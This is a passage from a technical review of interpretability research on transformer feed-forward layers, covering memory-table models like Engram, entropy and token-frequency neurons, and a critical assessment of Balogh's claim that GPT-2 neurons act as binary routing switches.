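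Cheng and colleagues compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts model that had the same number of parameters (26.7 billion), computation per token and training data. To keep the total the same after adding 5.7 billion parameters of tables, they cut the number of routed experts in each layer from 72 to 55. Engram scored higher on MMLU, a set of exam questions (60.4 against 57.4 for the mixture-of-experts model), and on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks (55.9 against 50.9). Their scores on PopQA, which asks about little-known subjects, were nearly the same (19.4 against 19.2).

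Engram's memory tables help more with reasoning than with obscure facts. Cheng and colleagues explain that the tables do some routine work that the early layers would otherwise do. They cite an earlier analysis in which a model took about six layers to represent "Diana, Princess of Wales" as one person and not as a country. With Engram, the representations in layer 5 were most similar to those in about layer 12 of the model without tables.

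Cheng and colleagues also varied the share of the models' parameters idle on any given token that went to tables. The best share was 20% to 25%. At about 60%, the model was only as good as one with no tables, and above that it was worse. They conclude that "memory cannot replace computation".

### Where context has to come in

Engram's placement matters because its gate uses context to determine whether the retrieved content fits. A single module worked best in layer 2, after one round of attention had added some context. It worked less well in layer 1 and in deeper layers, where the lookup comes too late to reduce the work of the early layers. Removing the gate was among the design changes that hurt performance most.

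In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the gates in two recent models with such tables, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. In the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", the DeepSeek model's gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". How much the same content matters can also depend on the sentence. For a row retrieved by "a good", the sum of the squared gates was 57 times as large in "key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason".

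Compressing the tables to about one bit per number left PopQA accuracy unchanged when the model used the compressed rows only to compute its gates, but lowered it by 4 points when the model used them only for content. A rough copy of a row is therefore enough to determine whether to use it, but the model needs the precise numbers to get the facts right.

A lookup can depend on context as well as on the token. *MoME* (Li, Sigal and Liao, 2026) gave each token several slots and used the residual stream to select among them, so that "python" could retrieve different content in texts about programming and about animals. In a small model, an ordinary token table lowered the loss from 0.8785 to 0.8633 bits per byte of text. Context-dependent slots with the same total memory lowered it only slightly further, to 0.8621.

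Addressing a small memory by context does not by itself make it as good as an ordinary layer. In *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)*, Zanarini, Ferrari and Lamma (2026) replaced every feed-forward layer with 128 learned vectors. The model uses the stream to estimate a starting point and a destination among these vectors, and writes the difference between them. Its perplexity was 36.58, compared with 26.85 for an ordinary model with 25% more parameters.

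### Do ordinary layers work this way?

These designs show that a model trained with a lookup table from the start can use it for part of its computation. As with the persistent vectors of 2019, this does not show that ordinary feed-forward layers also work by lookup, because training adapts the rest of the model to whatever components it has.

When Cheng and colleagues switched off Engram's tables after training, the model kept only 29% of its score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, but 93% of its score on C3, a reading comprehension test. In the DeepSeek model that Chen and colleagues studied, setting the tables to zero cut PopQA accuracy from 52.4% to 15.6%. Both models rely on their tables for facts. Yet Engram's comparison model, which had no tables, scored 48.8 on TriviaQA to Engram's 50.7, so it must have stored most of the same knowledge in its weights. Switching off a table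 therefore shows where one model stores its facts, but a model without the table could store them quite differently.

An ordinary model can compute what Engram looks up in a table. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) examines how a model processes words split into several tokens. Attention in layer 1 writes a small signal that identifies the first piece of the word, and the feed-forward layer combines this signal with the current token's embedding to represent the whole word. Zeroing the feed-forward layer's output lowered a score for the quality of this representation from 0.95 to 0.78. The representation resembles a table entry for the word, but the layer produces it by a continuous transformation of its input.

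Some evidence also suggests that an ordinary layer's work on a token varies with context. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) replaced single feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Medium with their best linear approximations. In layer 12, this noticeably raised the average loss for 221 tokens. Balogh found 149 of these tokens in other Wikipedia articles, where only 47 had a similar rise and for 40 the replacement lowered the loss. The correlation between a token's average effects in the two sets of text was 0.04, so the token's identity is almost no help in predicting whether the nonlinear part of the layer matters for it.

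This does not rule out a fixed contribution for each token, because a linear approximation could reproduce one. A more direct test would replace an ordinary layer's output with its average for the current token and measure how much the loss rises. If the loss hardly rose, a token table could do most of what the layer does. A large rise would mean that the layer depends on context, but the layer could still be using that context to look up stored content.

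## Neurons that adjust confidence instead of supplying content

The memory models differ on how a layer stores content, but in all of them the layer's output makes some next words more likely than others. A few neurons instead change how concentrated the language model's probabilities are and mostly leave the order of the words unchanged. Researchers began studying these neurons partly through a search for neurons that separately trained models share.

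### Neurons that recur across models

If two models trained from different random weights develop neurons that are active on the same text, those neurons are probably useful and not accidents of training. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for such neurons in five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. For each neuron in the first model, they found the neuron with the most strongly correlated activations in each of the other four, measured over 100 million tokens. They averaged the four correlations and subtracted the value they got when they replaced the other models' neurons with random mixtures of neurons from the same layer. This baseline is the correlation to expect if single neurons have no special status.

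Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its correlation exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5, a threshold they admit is not principled. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) passed. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 Small. Most neurons therefore have no close counterpart in a model trained on the same data.

The shared neurons seem unusually important. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) matched neurons in Pythia-160M with neurons in GPT-2 and found 2,672 shared ones out of 36,864. Zeroing them raised perplexity much more than zeroing the same number of other neurons from the same layers. But Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have unusually large weights, so a fairer control group would have had equally large weights.

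Many universal neurons fit the slot model's account of keys. The most common kind is active on a single word or word fragment. Eighteen of the 26 letters have a neuron that is most active on the letter itself and less active on tokens beginning with it. Other universal neurons respond to the previous token, to position, to grammatical features such as negation, or to topics.

Their outputs fit the memory model less well. Some neurons promote a set of related tokens, such as years, and others suppress one. In GPT-2 Medium, promoting neurons become more common from about the middle layers, but suppressing neurons outnumber them near the end. Suppressing neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a value held the likely continuation. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons respond when a year,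 for example, is plausible but not certain, and that several promoting and suppressing neurons together produce a better-calibrated estimate. They therefore revise the 2022 promotion account and argue that late layers both promote and suppress.

Other neurons, when active, make a particular attention head in a later layer attend more to the start-of-text token. Heads usually write very little from that token (in the median head of GPT-2 Medium, 19.4 times less than from other tokens), so the neuron effectively reduces the head's output. A list of the words favoured by the neuron's value vector would not show this effect.

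### How an entropy neuron works

Neuron 945 in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium has the fifteenth-largest weights in the model, yet its value adds almost the same amount to every word's score, which leaves the probabilities nearly unchanged. Training penalises large weights, so it should have shrunk these unless they helped the model. When Gurnee and colleagues forced the neuron to higher activations, the entropy of the prediction rose, meaning that the probability was spread more evenly over the vocabulary. They therefore named it an entropy neuron.

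Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out the mechanism, mainly in GPT-2 Small:

1. The unembedding barely responds to some directions in the stream. Of the 768 perpendicular directions into which one can divide its input, about 12 have almost no effect on any word's score. Stolfo and colleagues call these directions an effective null space.
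2. An entropy neuron's value is long and lies almost entirely in the null space. A random vector would have only about an eighth of its length there.
3. When the neuron is active, it therefore makes the stream longer while adding almost nothing to the word scores.
4. The final normalisation divides the stream by a measure of its size, which is now larger.
5. All the word scores shrink by the same factor, and softmax turns the smaller differences into more even probabilities.

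In a small example, the stream has three coordinates and the vocabulary is "tea" (1, 0, 0), "coffee" (0, 1, 0) and "milk" (0, −1, 0). No word uses the third coordinate, so it is the null space. The normalisation divides the stream by the root mean square of its coordinates, as in Llama models, without first subtracting their mean, as GPT-2 does. The stream starts as (5, 1, 1), whose root mean square is 3. An entropy neuron with value (0, 0, 5) and activation 2 changes it to (5, 1, 11), whose root mean square is 7.

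| Word | Score before normalisation | Without the neuron (÷ 3) | Probability | With the neuron (÷ 7) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 5 | 1.67 | 71% | 0.71 | 50% |
| coffee | 1 | 0.33 | 19% | 0.14 | 28% |
| milk | −1 | −0.33 | 10% | −0.14 | 21% |

The ranking stays the same, but the entropy rises from 0.78 to 1.03, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three words. The neuron's static score for every word is zero, so its whole effect comes from the change in σ.

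The effect also depends on what is already in the stream. If the third coordinate had been −11, the same output would have changed it to −1. The divisor would have fallen from 7 to 3, making the model more confident. This may be why Gurnee and colleagues sometimes saw entropy fall when they raised an entropy neuron's activation. They also found a neuron in the previous layer that writes in nearly the opposite direction to neuron 945 and usually lowers entropy.

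### Testing the mechanism

Stolfo and colleagues selected six neurons in GPT-2 Small's last layer because they have long value vectors but small effects on word scores. One is neuron 2123, the "exception neuron" that, according to Balogh, indicates which of two processing paths is active.

They replaced each neuron's activation with its average, over 25,600 tokens of web text, and measured the absolute change in loss. They then repeated the ablation but kept the normalisation's divisor at its original value. The first result is the neuron's total effect, and the second is its direct effect, without the change in scale. The share that passes through normalisation is

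1 − direct effect / total effect

In the toy model this share is 100%, because the neuron does nothing if the divisor stays at 3. The total and direct effects were about the same for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for the six entropy neurons the direct effect was substantially smaller than the total, and for some it was only a small fraction of it. The small direct effect is partly due to how Stolfo and colleagues chose the neurons, so the large total effect is more informative.

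They found similar neurons in GPT-2 Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. Normalisation accounted for about 80% of the effect in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma. Differences in training may partly explain this gap. Of two versions of Pythia 160M, the one trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, had a more pronounced null space.

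Baroni and colleagues checked the mechanism in GPT-2 Medium by fine-tuning the model to work with a constant divisor. Replacing the activations of its three strongest entropy neurons with their averages raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the altered one, which suggests that the neurons have no other important route to the prediction. The altered model was also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86 originally. Baroni and colleagues doubt that losing the entropy neurons' effect explains all of the overconfidence, since the rest of the network also had to adapt to unnormalised inputs.

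### What entropy neurons do in ordinary text

An entropy neuron slightly worsens correct predictions but reduces the loss from confident mistakes. In an example from Stolfo and colleagues, the text contains the misspelled phrase "Skin Peeling and Mesotheraphy". After "Mes", GPT-2 Small confidently predicted "otherapy", the correct spelling. Neuron 2378's strong activation at that point left more probability for the token that actually followed, which reduced the loss.

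Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each repeated immediately so that the second copy was easier to predict. During the repetition, the model's loss and entropy both fell, and neuron 2378 became much more active. Capping that neuron's activation at its average from the first copy reduced entropy by up to a further 70%. Capping some of the others, including neuron 2123, slightly raised entropy, so the six neurons do not all change entropy in the same direction.

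The activation of neuron 2378 depends on induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it. When Stolfo and colleagues disabled three of these heads by forcing them to attend only to the first token, the neuron's activation fell almost to its level during the first reading of the text. The neuron therefore responds to a recognisable pattern, repetition, even though its value does not promote particular words.

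Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, asked whether entropy neurons also affect which answer a model gives. They used prompts that state a falsehood and then repeat its beginning, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". The model can copy "Japanese" or answer "English" from memory. In Phi-1.5, they replaced the activations of 12 entropy neurons, about 0.15% of the last layer, with their average values. When the model had given neither answer before, it switched to copying in 2.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% after ablating random neurons. When it had answered from memory, it switched in only 0.4% of cases, compared with 0.2% for random neurons.

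Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons inhibit copying. The effect is real but small, and almost all answers stayed the same. The model always gave its top-ranked word, so the few answers that changed show that entropy neurons can alter the ranking. The researchers also found that the entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B have relatively short values, so a long value does not reliably identify entropy neurons in every model.

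Entropy neurons don't explain every difference in confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, although this training is known to change their confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) distinguishes the calibration of next-token probabilities, which these neurons affect, from the confidence a model expresses in words.

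### Token frequency neurons

A model with little information about the next word can still use how common each word is in general. Stolfo and colleagues found that when Pythia 410M is less certain, its predictions tend to be closer to these word frequencies. They then looked for neurons that control how close the predictions are to them.

Let p_w be the frequency of word w in the training data. The direction they studied gives each word the score log p_w, minus the average over the vocabulary. Adding a times this direction to the word scores multiplies each unnormalised probability by

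exp(a log p_w) = p_w^a

leaving out a constant that is the same for all words. If "the" is 100 times as common as "tea" and a is 0.5, the odds of "the" against "tea" become 10 times higher. If a is −0.5, they become 10 times lower. Unlike an entropy neuron, a neuron that writes in this direction does favour some words over others, but it favours them for being common or rare and not for their meaning.

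Stolfo and colleagues again compared total and direct effects. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss, then repeated the test while holding the scores' component along the frequency direction fixed. Holding it fixed substantially reduced the change in loss for five neurons in the last layer of Pythia 410M. They also found token frequency neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B.

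One of the five, neuron 417, raises entropy and moves the prediction closer to general word frequencies, even though its value suppresses common words and promotes rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues explain that the model, on average, gives common words more probability than their frequency warrants, so moving towards those frequencies makes common words less likely. Someone who read only the neuron's word list could easily mistake it for a store of rare words.

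### Strengthening and weakening what is already there

Confidence also depends on whether neurons reinforce or reduce the guesses already in the stream. Gerstner and Schütze classify gated neurons by the cosine similarity between the value and each of the two input vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite vectors. They count vectors as unrelated if their similarity is between −0.5 and 0.5. The classification does not depend on the sign of the gate's similarity to the value.

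| Key and value | Gate related to value | Gate unrelated to value |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | enrichment | conditional enrichment |
| Opposed | depletion | conditional depletion |
| Unrelated | proportional change | orthogonal output |

Enrichment neurons strengthen a direction they detect, and depletion neurons weaken it. The conditional versions do this only when the gate detects something else. For example, a neuron could strengthen "review" only where the text calls for a verb. A proportional change neuron detects a direction with its gate and uses the key to set how much of it to add or subtract. An orthogonal output neuron writes in a direction unrelated to either input, so it is the closest of these types to a slot that pairs a pattern with different content.

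In Llama-3.2-3B, about 25% of neurons write in a direction they also read, and up to half do so in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons. The remaining 75% are classified as orthogonal output, but most of them also tend to strengthen or weaken their input, so the proportions depend heavily on the classification threshold.

Enrichment neurons, which strengthen what they detect, are compatible with the memory model. For example, a neuron that detects "Ireland" and writes "Dublin" would count as enrichment if the two vectors are similar enough. It is harder to describe depletion neurons as recalling something, since they weaken what they detect. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that depletion neurons in the last layers remove information no longer needed for the prediction, but they classified neurons from their weights alone and left ablations to later work.

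One of their own examples shows that weights are not enough to predict how a neuron activates. Neuron 9634 in the last layer of OLMo-7B has a value close to "again", while its gate and key both point away from "again". Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, recorded its activations over 20 million tokens. Because the gate and key are similar, they expected the products of each with the input to have the same sign, making the activation positive. But 67.7% of the time, the gate product was positive and the key product was negative.

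The neuron was easiest to interpret in the 17.3% of cases where both products were negative. In these cases, "again" was often the right next word, as after "once". Suppose the gate product is −1 and the key product is −3. Swish turns −1 into −0.27, so the activation is −0.27 × −3 = 0.81, and the neuron adds "again" to a stream that already favours it. A depletion neuron can therefore strengthen what it detects when Swish gives a small negative output. These activations never exceeded 1.58, in a full range of −5.12 to 3.48, so a list of the neuron's strongest activations would not include them.

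### What a memory theorist can reply

Defenders of the slot model can point out that entropy neurons are rare. Stolfo and colleagues studied six among the 3,072 neurons in GPT-2 Small's last layer, and Voita and colleagues had already concluded that the slot model describes only some neurons. This defense is weaker for suppression and depletion neurons, which are common in the last layers, and even a few neurons can have a large effect on the loss.

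They can also argue that a value can store a correction. A suppressing neuron would then pair "a year is plausible" with "make years less likely", and a token frequency neuron would pair uncertainty with a table of word frequencies. Both values are still fixed content that the layer retrieves when a pattern matches. They would have to give up Geva and colleagues' original conjecture that values hold the words likely to come next, but they could keep the idea of a lookup.

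The reply is least convincing for entropy neurons. Their fixed output can't be read consistently as a correction to particular words, because its effect on each word's score depends on that word's existing score and on the size of the whole stream. The distributed memory theory can accommodate these neurons more easily because it allows a layer to store any vector, including one in the null space, but for the same reason it would not have predicted them.

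## The routing model: neurons as switches

The memory models describe what neurons write. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, March 2026) instead examines which tokens need the layer's nonlinearity. Balogh argues that each token either needs it or doesn't, and that one can tell which from the neurons that are active. Balogh calls this binary routing of continuous signals, because the signal stays continuous and the sizes of the activations still affect what the layer writes. The main example is the last layer of GPT-2 Small, where seven neurons that are active on most tokens tend to be inactive when an eighth is active.

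### What is already exact

The claim builds on a theorem by Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), who proved in *Mad Max* that a large class of ReLU networks is piecewise affine. The input space divides into regions, and within each region the network computes one affine function, meaning that it multiplies the input by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector.

For a single feed-forward layer, this is easy to see. ReLU has two regions, below and above zero, as *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) explains. Once we know which neurons are active, we can drop the others and remove ReLU from the equation:

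output = sum over active neurons of (kᵢ · x + bᵢ)vᵢ, plus c

In the three-neuron ReLU layer from the first section, neurons 1 and 3 are active at x = (2, 1). As long as only those two are active, the output is

(2 − x₁ − x₂, 2x₁ + x₂ − 2)

which gives (−1, 3), as before. If x₂ rises above x₁, neuron 2 becomes active and adds (3x₂ − 3x₁, 0). This addition is zero on the boundary, so the output doesn't jump. Each neuron is therefore a switch in a limited sense: it turns its own term on and off, and the term grows gradually from zero.

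The matrix in each region is the sum of the outer products vᵢkᵢᵀ over the active neurons. A distributed memory is also a sum of outer products, but here the terms in the sum change from token to token. The switching and memory accounts are therefore compatible descriptions of the same algebra.

The theorem is exact, but it doesn't simplify the layer much. Three neurons can divide a two-dimensional input space into seven regions. A ReLU layer with GPT-2 Small's dimensions could have more than 10⁷⁰⁰ regions, so two tokens would rarely share one. Balogh also makes the empirical claim that on real text, a few on-off states are enough to separate the tokens that need nonlinear processing from those that don't.

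Balogh counts a token as linear if one affine function, the same for all tokens, gives nearly the same output as the layer for that token. Linearity within a region can't distinguish linear tokens from nonlinear ones, because a ReLU layer is linear within every region.

GPT-2 also uses GELU, which is not piecewise affine, so *Mad Max* covers it only by approximation. Balestriero and Baraniuk showed in *From Hard to Soft* (2018) that some smooth functions, including Swish, can be treated as a compromise between choosing a region and blending regions. GELU has a similar form. At z = 0.5 it passes on 69% of its input, so the neuron is neither fully on nor fully off. If GPT-2's neurons behave like switches, training must keep their inputs mostly out of this middle range.

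### The nonlinear residual

To measure nonlinearity, Balogh fits the affine function Ax + b that best predicts the layer's output over many tokens, and subtracts it:

residual(x) = MLP(x) − (Ax + b)

The length of this vector is the token's nonlinearity score. In GPT-2 Small, the average score ranges from 8.2 in layer 1 to 44.1 in layer 11.

Here is the calculation for a single ReLU neuron with value 1 on five equally common inputs. The last row is the best quadratic fit to the residual.

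| Input z | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Best line, 0.6 + 0.5z | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Residual | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Quadratic fit | 0.43 | −0.21 | −0.43 | −0.21 | 0.43 |

The residual is the same at −2, where the neuron is off, and at 2, where it is on. It is largest at 0, the switching point. A token's score therefore measures how far the output is from an average trend, and a high score does not mean a switch has turned on.

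The affine part alone often does well. The table shows how much perplexity rose in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* when Balogh replaced single layers with their affine fits.

| Model | Cheapest layer to replace | Most expensive layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium (layers 1 to 23) | +1.6% | +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | +0.38% | +3.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | +1.9% | +513% |

These results make it plausible that many tokens need only linear processing, at least in GPT-2. They do not establish whether the other tokens form a separate group.

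### The polynomial and clustering tests

Balogh's first evidence that neurons act as switches is that smooth functions predict the residual poorly. If the residual varied smoothly with the input, a polynomial of moderate degree should predict it. Balogh reduced each input to its main principal components and fitted polynomials of degree 2 to 7. On held-out tokens, the polynomials explained at most 6% of the residual's variance in layer 9 and 26% in layer 11.

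Balogh then considered whether the layer might combine several smooth functions, like the strands of an infinity symbol, which are each smooth although no single function describes the curve where they cross. If so, sorting tokens into clusters and fitting each cluster separately should reveal those functions. Five clustering methods failed to do this, and adding information about the context didn't help. The one exception was paragraph breaks, which a low-degree polynomial fit well. Balogh concludes that the layer's nonlinear part consists of switching decisions.

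The paper's summary says the fits never exceed 6% "for highly nonlinear layers". But layer 11, where they reach 26%, has the highest average nonlinearity score and the clearest switching pattern in the model.

A bigger problem is that the polynomials may have had too many terms to estimate. A cubic polynomial in 50 components has 23,426 terms if it includes every product of coordinates, and Balogh had about 7,000 training tokens. A fit with three times as many terms as tokens can easily miss a smooth function. A degree-7 polynomial would have 264 million terms, so the higher-degree fits probably left out products or used fewer components. But a polynomial with only powers of single coordinates can't represent x₁x₂, and if the two coordinates are independent and centred on zero, it explains none of that product's variance.

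Balogh's sensitivity check partly answers the first objection. It repeated the cubic fit in layer 9 on 100,000 tokens with different numbers of components. The table gives the results at one of the four settings of the penalty on large coefficients.

| Components | Terms with all products | Terms with powers only | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 286 | 31 | 3.9% |
| 20 | 1,771 | 61 | 4.3% |
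| 50 | 23,426 | 151 | 4.1% |
| 100 | 176,851 | 301 | 3.8% |

The fit did no better with 10 components, even though there were plenty of tokens for every term, so too little data can't be the whole explanation. The results also stayed nearly constant, which would be surprising if the number of terms had really grown from 286 to 176,851. This is a reason to suspect that the fits left out products.

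Using fewer components discards part of the input. In three layers of GPT-2 Medium, 50 components kept only 37% to 61% of the variance. Suppose the nonlinear part of a layer were exactly quadratic, with random coefficients, and the components kept half of the input's variance. Even a perfect fit would then explain only about a quarter of the residual, because a product can be computed only if both of its coordinates are kept. But in that case the results should have improved as Balogh added components, and they did not. The tests are good evidence that the residual in layer 9 is not a simple function of a few main directions, but much weaker evidence that it is not a smooth function of the whole input.

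### Would a switch fail the test?

Even if the polynomial's failure were valid, it would not be evidence for switches in particular. The single ReLU neuron in the earlier table is as sharp a switch as these networks contain, yet the quadratic explains 92% of its residual. Balogh's exception is consistent with this, since the polynomial succeeded on paragraph breaks, which Balogh describes as a case with one condition and one outcome.

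Rarely active neurons are harder to fit with a quadratic. If a ReLU neuron's input is normally distributed, a quadratic explains about 88% of the variance left over from a linear fit when the neuron is active half the time, but only 28% when it is active about 2% of the time. Thousands of neurons with different keys would make the fit harder still. But these difficulties come from rare events and the number of directions, and a layer of smooth functions could have both.

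Polynomials have done much better elsewhere. In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) approximated a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained to recognise handwritten digits, using quadratics that explained over 95% of the variance in its output. Between about 500 and 4,000 training steps, the best linear fit grew sharply worse while the quadratic fit hardly changed, so much of the nonlinearity the network learned was quadratic.

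The 95% is not directly comparable with Balogh's figures because it includes the variance that a linear function can explain. In the single-neuron example, the quadratic explains 98% of the output but 92% of the residual. Digit images are also much simpler than text. The study's method is more useful for this question. Belrose and Rigg calculate the best polynomial from the network's weights, assuming that inputs follow a bell curve or a mixture of bell curves, so they don't need a large sample of inputs to estimate each coefficient. A full quadratic in GPT-2 Small's 768 stream coordinates would have 295,296 products, far too many to estimate from 7,000 tokens. Even for digits, they could not solve the mixture case exactly, so they started from a simpler solution and refined it on samples. They suggest applying the approach to transformers, which would be a fairer test of Balogh's premise.

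They also point out that "bilinear" layers perform about as well as gated ones. A bilinear neuron is a gated neuron without the Swish function:

hᵢ = (gᵢ · x)(kᵢ · x)

Its activation is exactly quadratic in x and has no flat "off" region. Language modelling therefore doesn't require feed-forward layers with ReLU-style switches, though this doesn't show what GPT-2 learned with GELU.

### Yes-or-no features of eight neurons

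Balogh's positive evidence comes from eight neurons in layer 11. Balogh chose the neurons whose firing rates differed most between tokens with "barely nonlinear" processing and tokens that the affine function handled well. Each neuron gives one yes-or-no feature per token, depending on whether its activation exceeds the threshold. Balogh then compared these features with the activations themselves on two tasks.

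| Task | Yes-or-no features | Activations | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the token among the most nonlinear 25%? | 79.2% correct | 78.8% correct | 75% |
| How long is the layer's output vector? | 22% of variance | 36% of variance | 0% |

Reducing the activations to yes or no loses nothing on the first task, so Balogh concludes that routing is binary. Magnitudes help on the second task, so Balogh also concludes that they matter for how much the layer writes.

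The first result is less impressive given that a predictor that always answered "no" would be right 75% of the time. Both sets of features add only about four percentage points to that, and two weak predictors can perform equally well without either capturing the decision. The yes-or-no features can't contain more information than the activations Balogh computed them from, so their 0.4-point lead must come from chance or from the use of logistic regression, a simple predictor that weights each activation in proportion to its size. A more flexible predictor might make better use of the activations.

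Decision trees did slightly better. A tree that used at most three yes-or-no tests of neurons per token reached 80.7% accuracy on the linear-or-nonlinear decision, against a baseline of 74.7%. A tree that used up to five tests sorted tokens into five levels of nonlinearity with 34.7% accuracy, against a baseline of 25.2%. The neurons carry some information about how nonlinear a token's processing is, but the first tree removed only about a quarter of the baseline's errors, and the second only about an eighth.

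A more basic problem is that Balogh made the first task binary by cutting a continuous score at its 75th percentile. One could split people's heights the same way and predict "tall" from a few yes-or-no questions, but this would not show that height comes in two kinds. The two tasks also predict different things, one based on the residual and the other on the whole output. A cleaner comparison would test how well each set of features predicts the length of the residual, without a cutoff.

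Balogh also presents the eight features as a readable program. The pattern with only neuron 2821 active was 41 times as common among the barely nonlinear tokens as among the linear ones, and it typically occurred on function words such as "a", "and" and "is". When neuron 2600 was also active, the tokens were typically subject pronouns and auxiliaries. Balogh compares the layer to a soft part-of-speech tagger.

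*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* gives a reason for caution about such labels. Balogh trained a small classifier to decide when an affine function could replace a layer of GPT-2 Medium, and at first it seemed to separate function words from content words. Its decisions had a correlation of 0.18 to 0.62 with whether a word was a function word, depending on the layer. But the correlation between being a function word and how much the replacement actually hurt the model's performance was only 0.002 in layer 1 and 0.05 in layer 23. Balogh calls this a cautionary tale and recommends testing such interpretations on other collections of text, a test that the patterns in GPT-2 Small also need.

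### Is the need itself yes or no?

A long residual doesn't necessarily matter for the prediction. An entropy neuron, for example, can write a long vector that adds almost nothing to any word's score. The loss is a more direct measure of need. For each token, Balogh calculated

δ = loss with the affine replacement − loss with the original layer

In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median δ was 0.003 and the 95th percentile was 0.45, so the nonlinearity matters little for most tokens but a great deal for a few. These figures are consistent with two distinct groups of tokens, but also with a single long-tailed distribution, which is how Balogh describes the data. Two separate peaks would be better evidence that a token either needs the nonlinearity or doesn't.

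Balogh also looked for regions of the residual stream where tokens consistently needed the nonlinear layer, or consistently did not. In each of three layers, k-means sorted 15,000 tokens into 20 clusters, but none of the 60 clusters was consistent either way. The values of δ varied far more within a cluster than the cluster averages differed from zero. In the other paper, Balogh treats this result as evidence against smooth functions, but it counts equally against the idea that groups of tokens share a routing decision. Neither conclusion is secure, because the clustering again used only 50 components, and the boundary between tokens that need the nonlinear layer and tokens that don't may not necessarily follow the gaps between clusters.

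The small classifier, which Balogh calls a gate, was poor at classifying individual tokens. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random token from one group above a random token from the other, was between 0.54 and 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing. It could still send 25% to 56% of tokens through the affine function while raising perplexity by less than 1%. Balogh explains that mistakes usually have little effect because δ is close to zero for most tokens. The gate's success therefore depends on the skewed distribution of δ and doesn't require a clear routing decision in the network.

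Balogh goes further and argues that the nonlinearity in some middle layers is harmful. Replacing four layers of GPT-2 Medium with affine functions and training the rest of the model further lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text by 13.5%, but the same amount of training without any replacement lowered it by 14.8%. Only a version with trainable gates, which could mix the affine and nonlinear outputs in any proportion, did better than this control, lowering perplexity by 17.3%. This result supports using less nonlinearity in those layers, but it is not evidence that each token should get only the affine or only the nonlinear output.

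### Switch or indicator

Despite the term "routing", neurons in a feed-forward layer don't control where a token goes next, because the layer has no alternative paths. All the neurons compute their activations in parallel, so none can turn off another in the same layer or let the token skip the layer. A neuron can only affect what later layers receive, and neurons in the last layer can't do this because no layer follows.

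Balogh accepts much of this in *Darkness Visible* (April 2026), which describes the routing program as "diagnostic, not causal". The program summarises which neurons tend to be active together, and neuron 2123, the eighth neuron in the pattern, indicates which group is active without controlling it. On this weaker reading, the routing model is a claim about correlations among activations, and researchers can test it without finding a neuron that controls the routing.

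Even when a neuron has two clear states, how well an on-or-off description fits it depends on the threshold. Neuron 2123 has the two-peaked distribution expected of a switch, with one peak near 0.3 and a smaller one above 1.5. A threshold of 0.1 counts most of both peaks as "on", so the neuron is classed as active on 70.9% of tokens, compared with 11.3% for a threshold of 1.0, which lies between the peaks.

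## Consensus and exception neurons in GPT-2 Small

GPT-2 Small's last feed-forward layer, layer 11, has seven consensus neurons, which are active on most tokens, and one exception neuron, neuron 2123. Balogh described these eight neurons in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* in March 2026, and expanded the account to 27 neurons a month later in *Darkness Visible*. Several counts differ between the two papers, even though both use the same model and about half a million tokens from the same collection of Wikipedia articles.

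### How Balogh found the eight neurons

Balogh scored each token by the length of its nonlinear residual, the part of the layer's output that the best affine function misses. Balogh then compared how often each of the layer's 3,072 neurons fired on the 25% of tokens with the lowest scores and on the 5% with the highest, counting a neuron as firing if its GELU output was above 0.1. The table lists the eight neurons with the largest differences. Only neuron 2600 is also among the eight that Balogh used as yes-or-no features, because Balogh chose those by comparing different groups of tokens.

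| Neuron | Lowest-scoring 25% | Highest-scoring 5% | All tokens | Tokens with 2123 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2123 | 0.4% | 80.7% | 11% | 100% |
| 2 | 99.1% | 26.1% | 78% | 32% |
| 2361 | 93.2% | 22.6% | 72% | 39% |
| 2460 | 86.1% | 19.8% | 79% | 25% |
| 2928 | 80.4% | 16.2% | 87% | 33% |
| 1831 | 79.9% | 17.7% | 69% | 15% |
| 1245 | 82.3% | 20.8% | 79% | 22% |
| 2600 | 74.7% | 16.1% | 57% | 40% |

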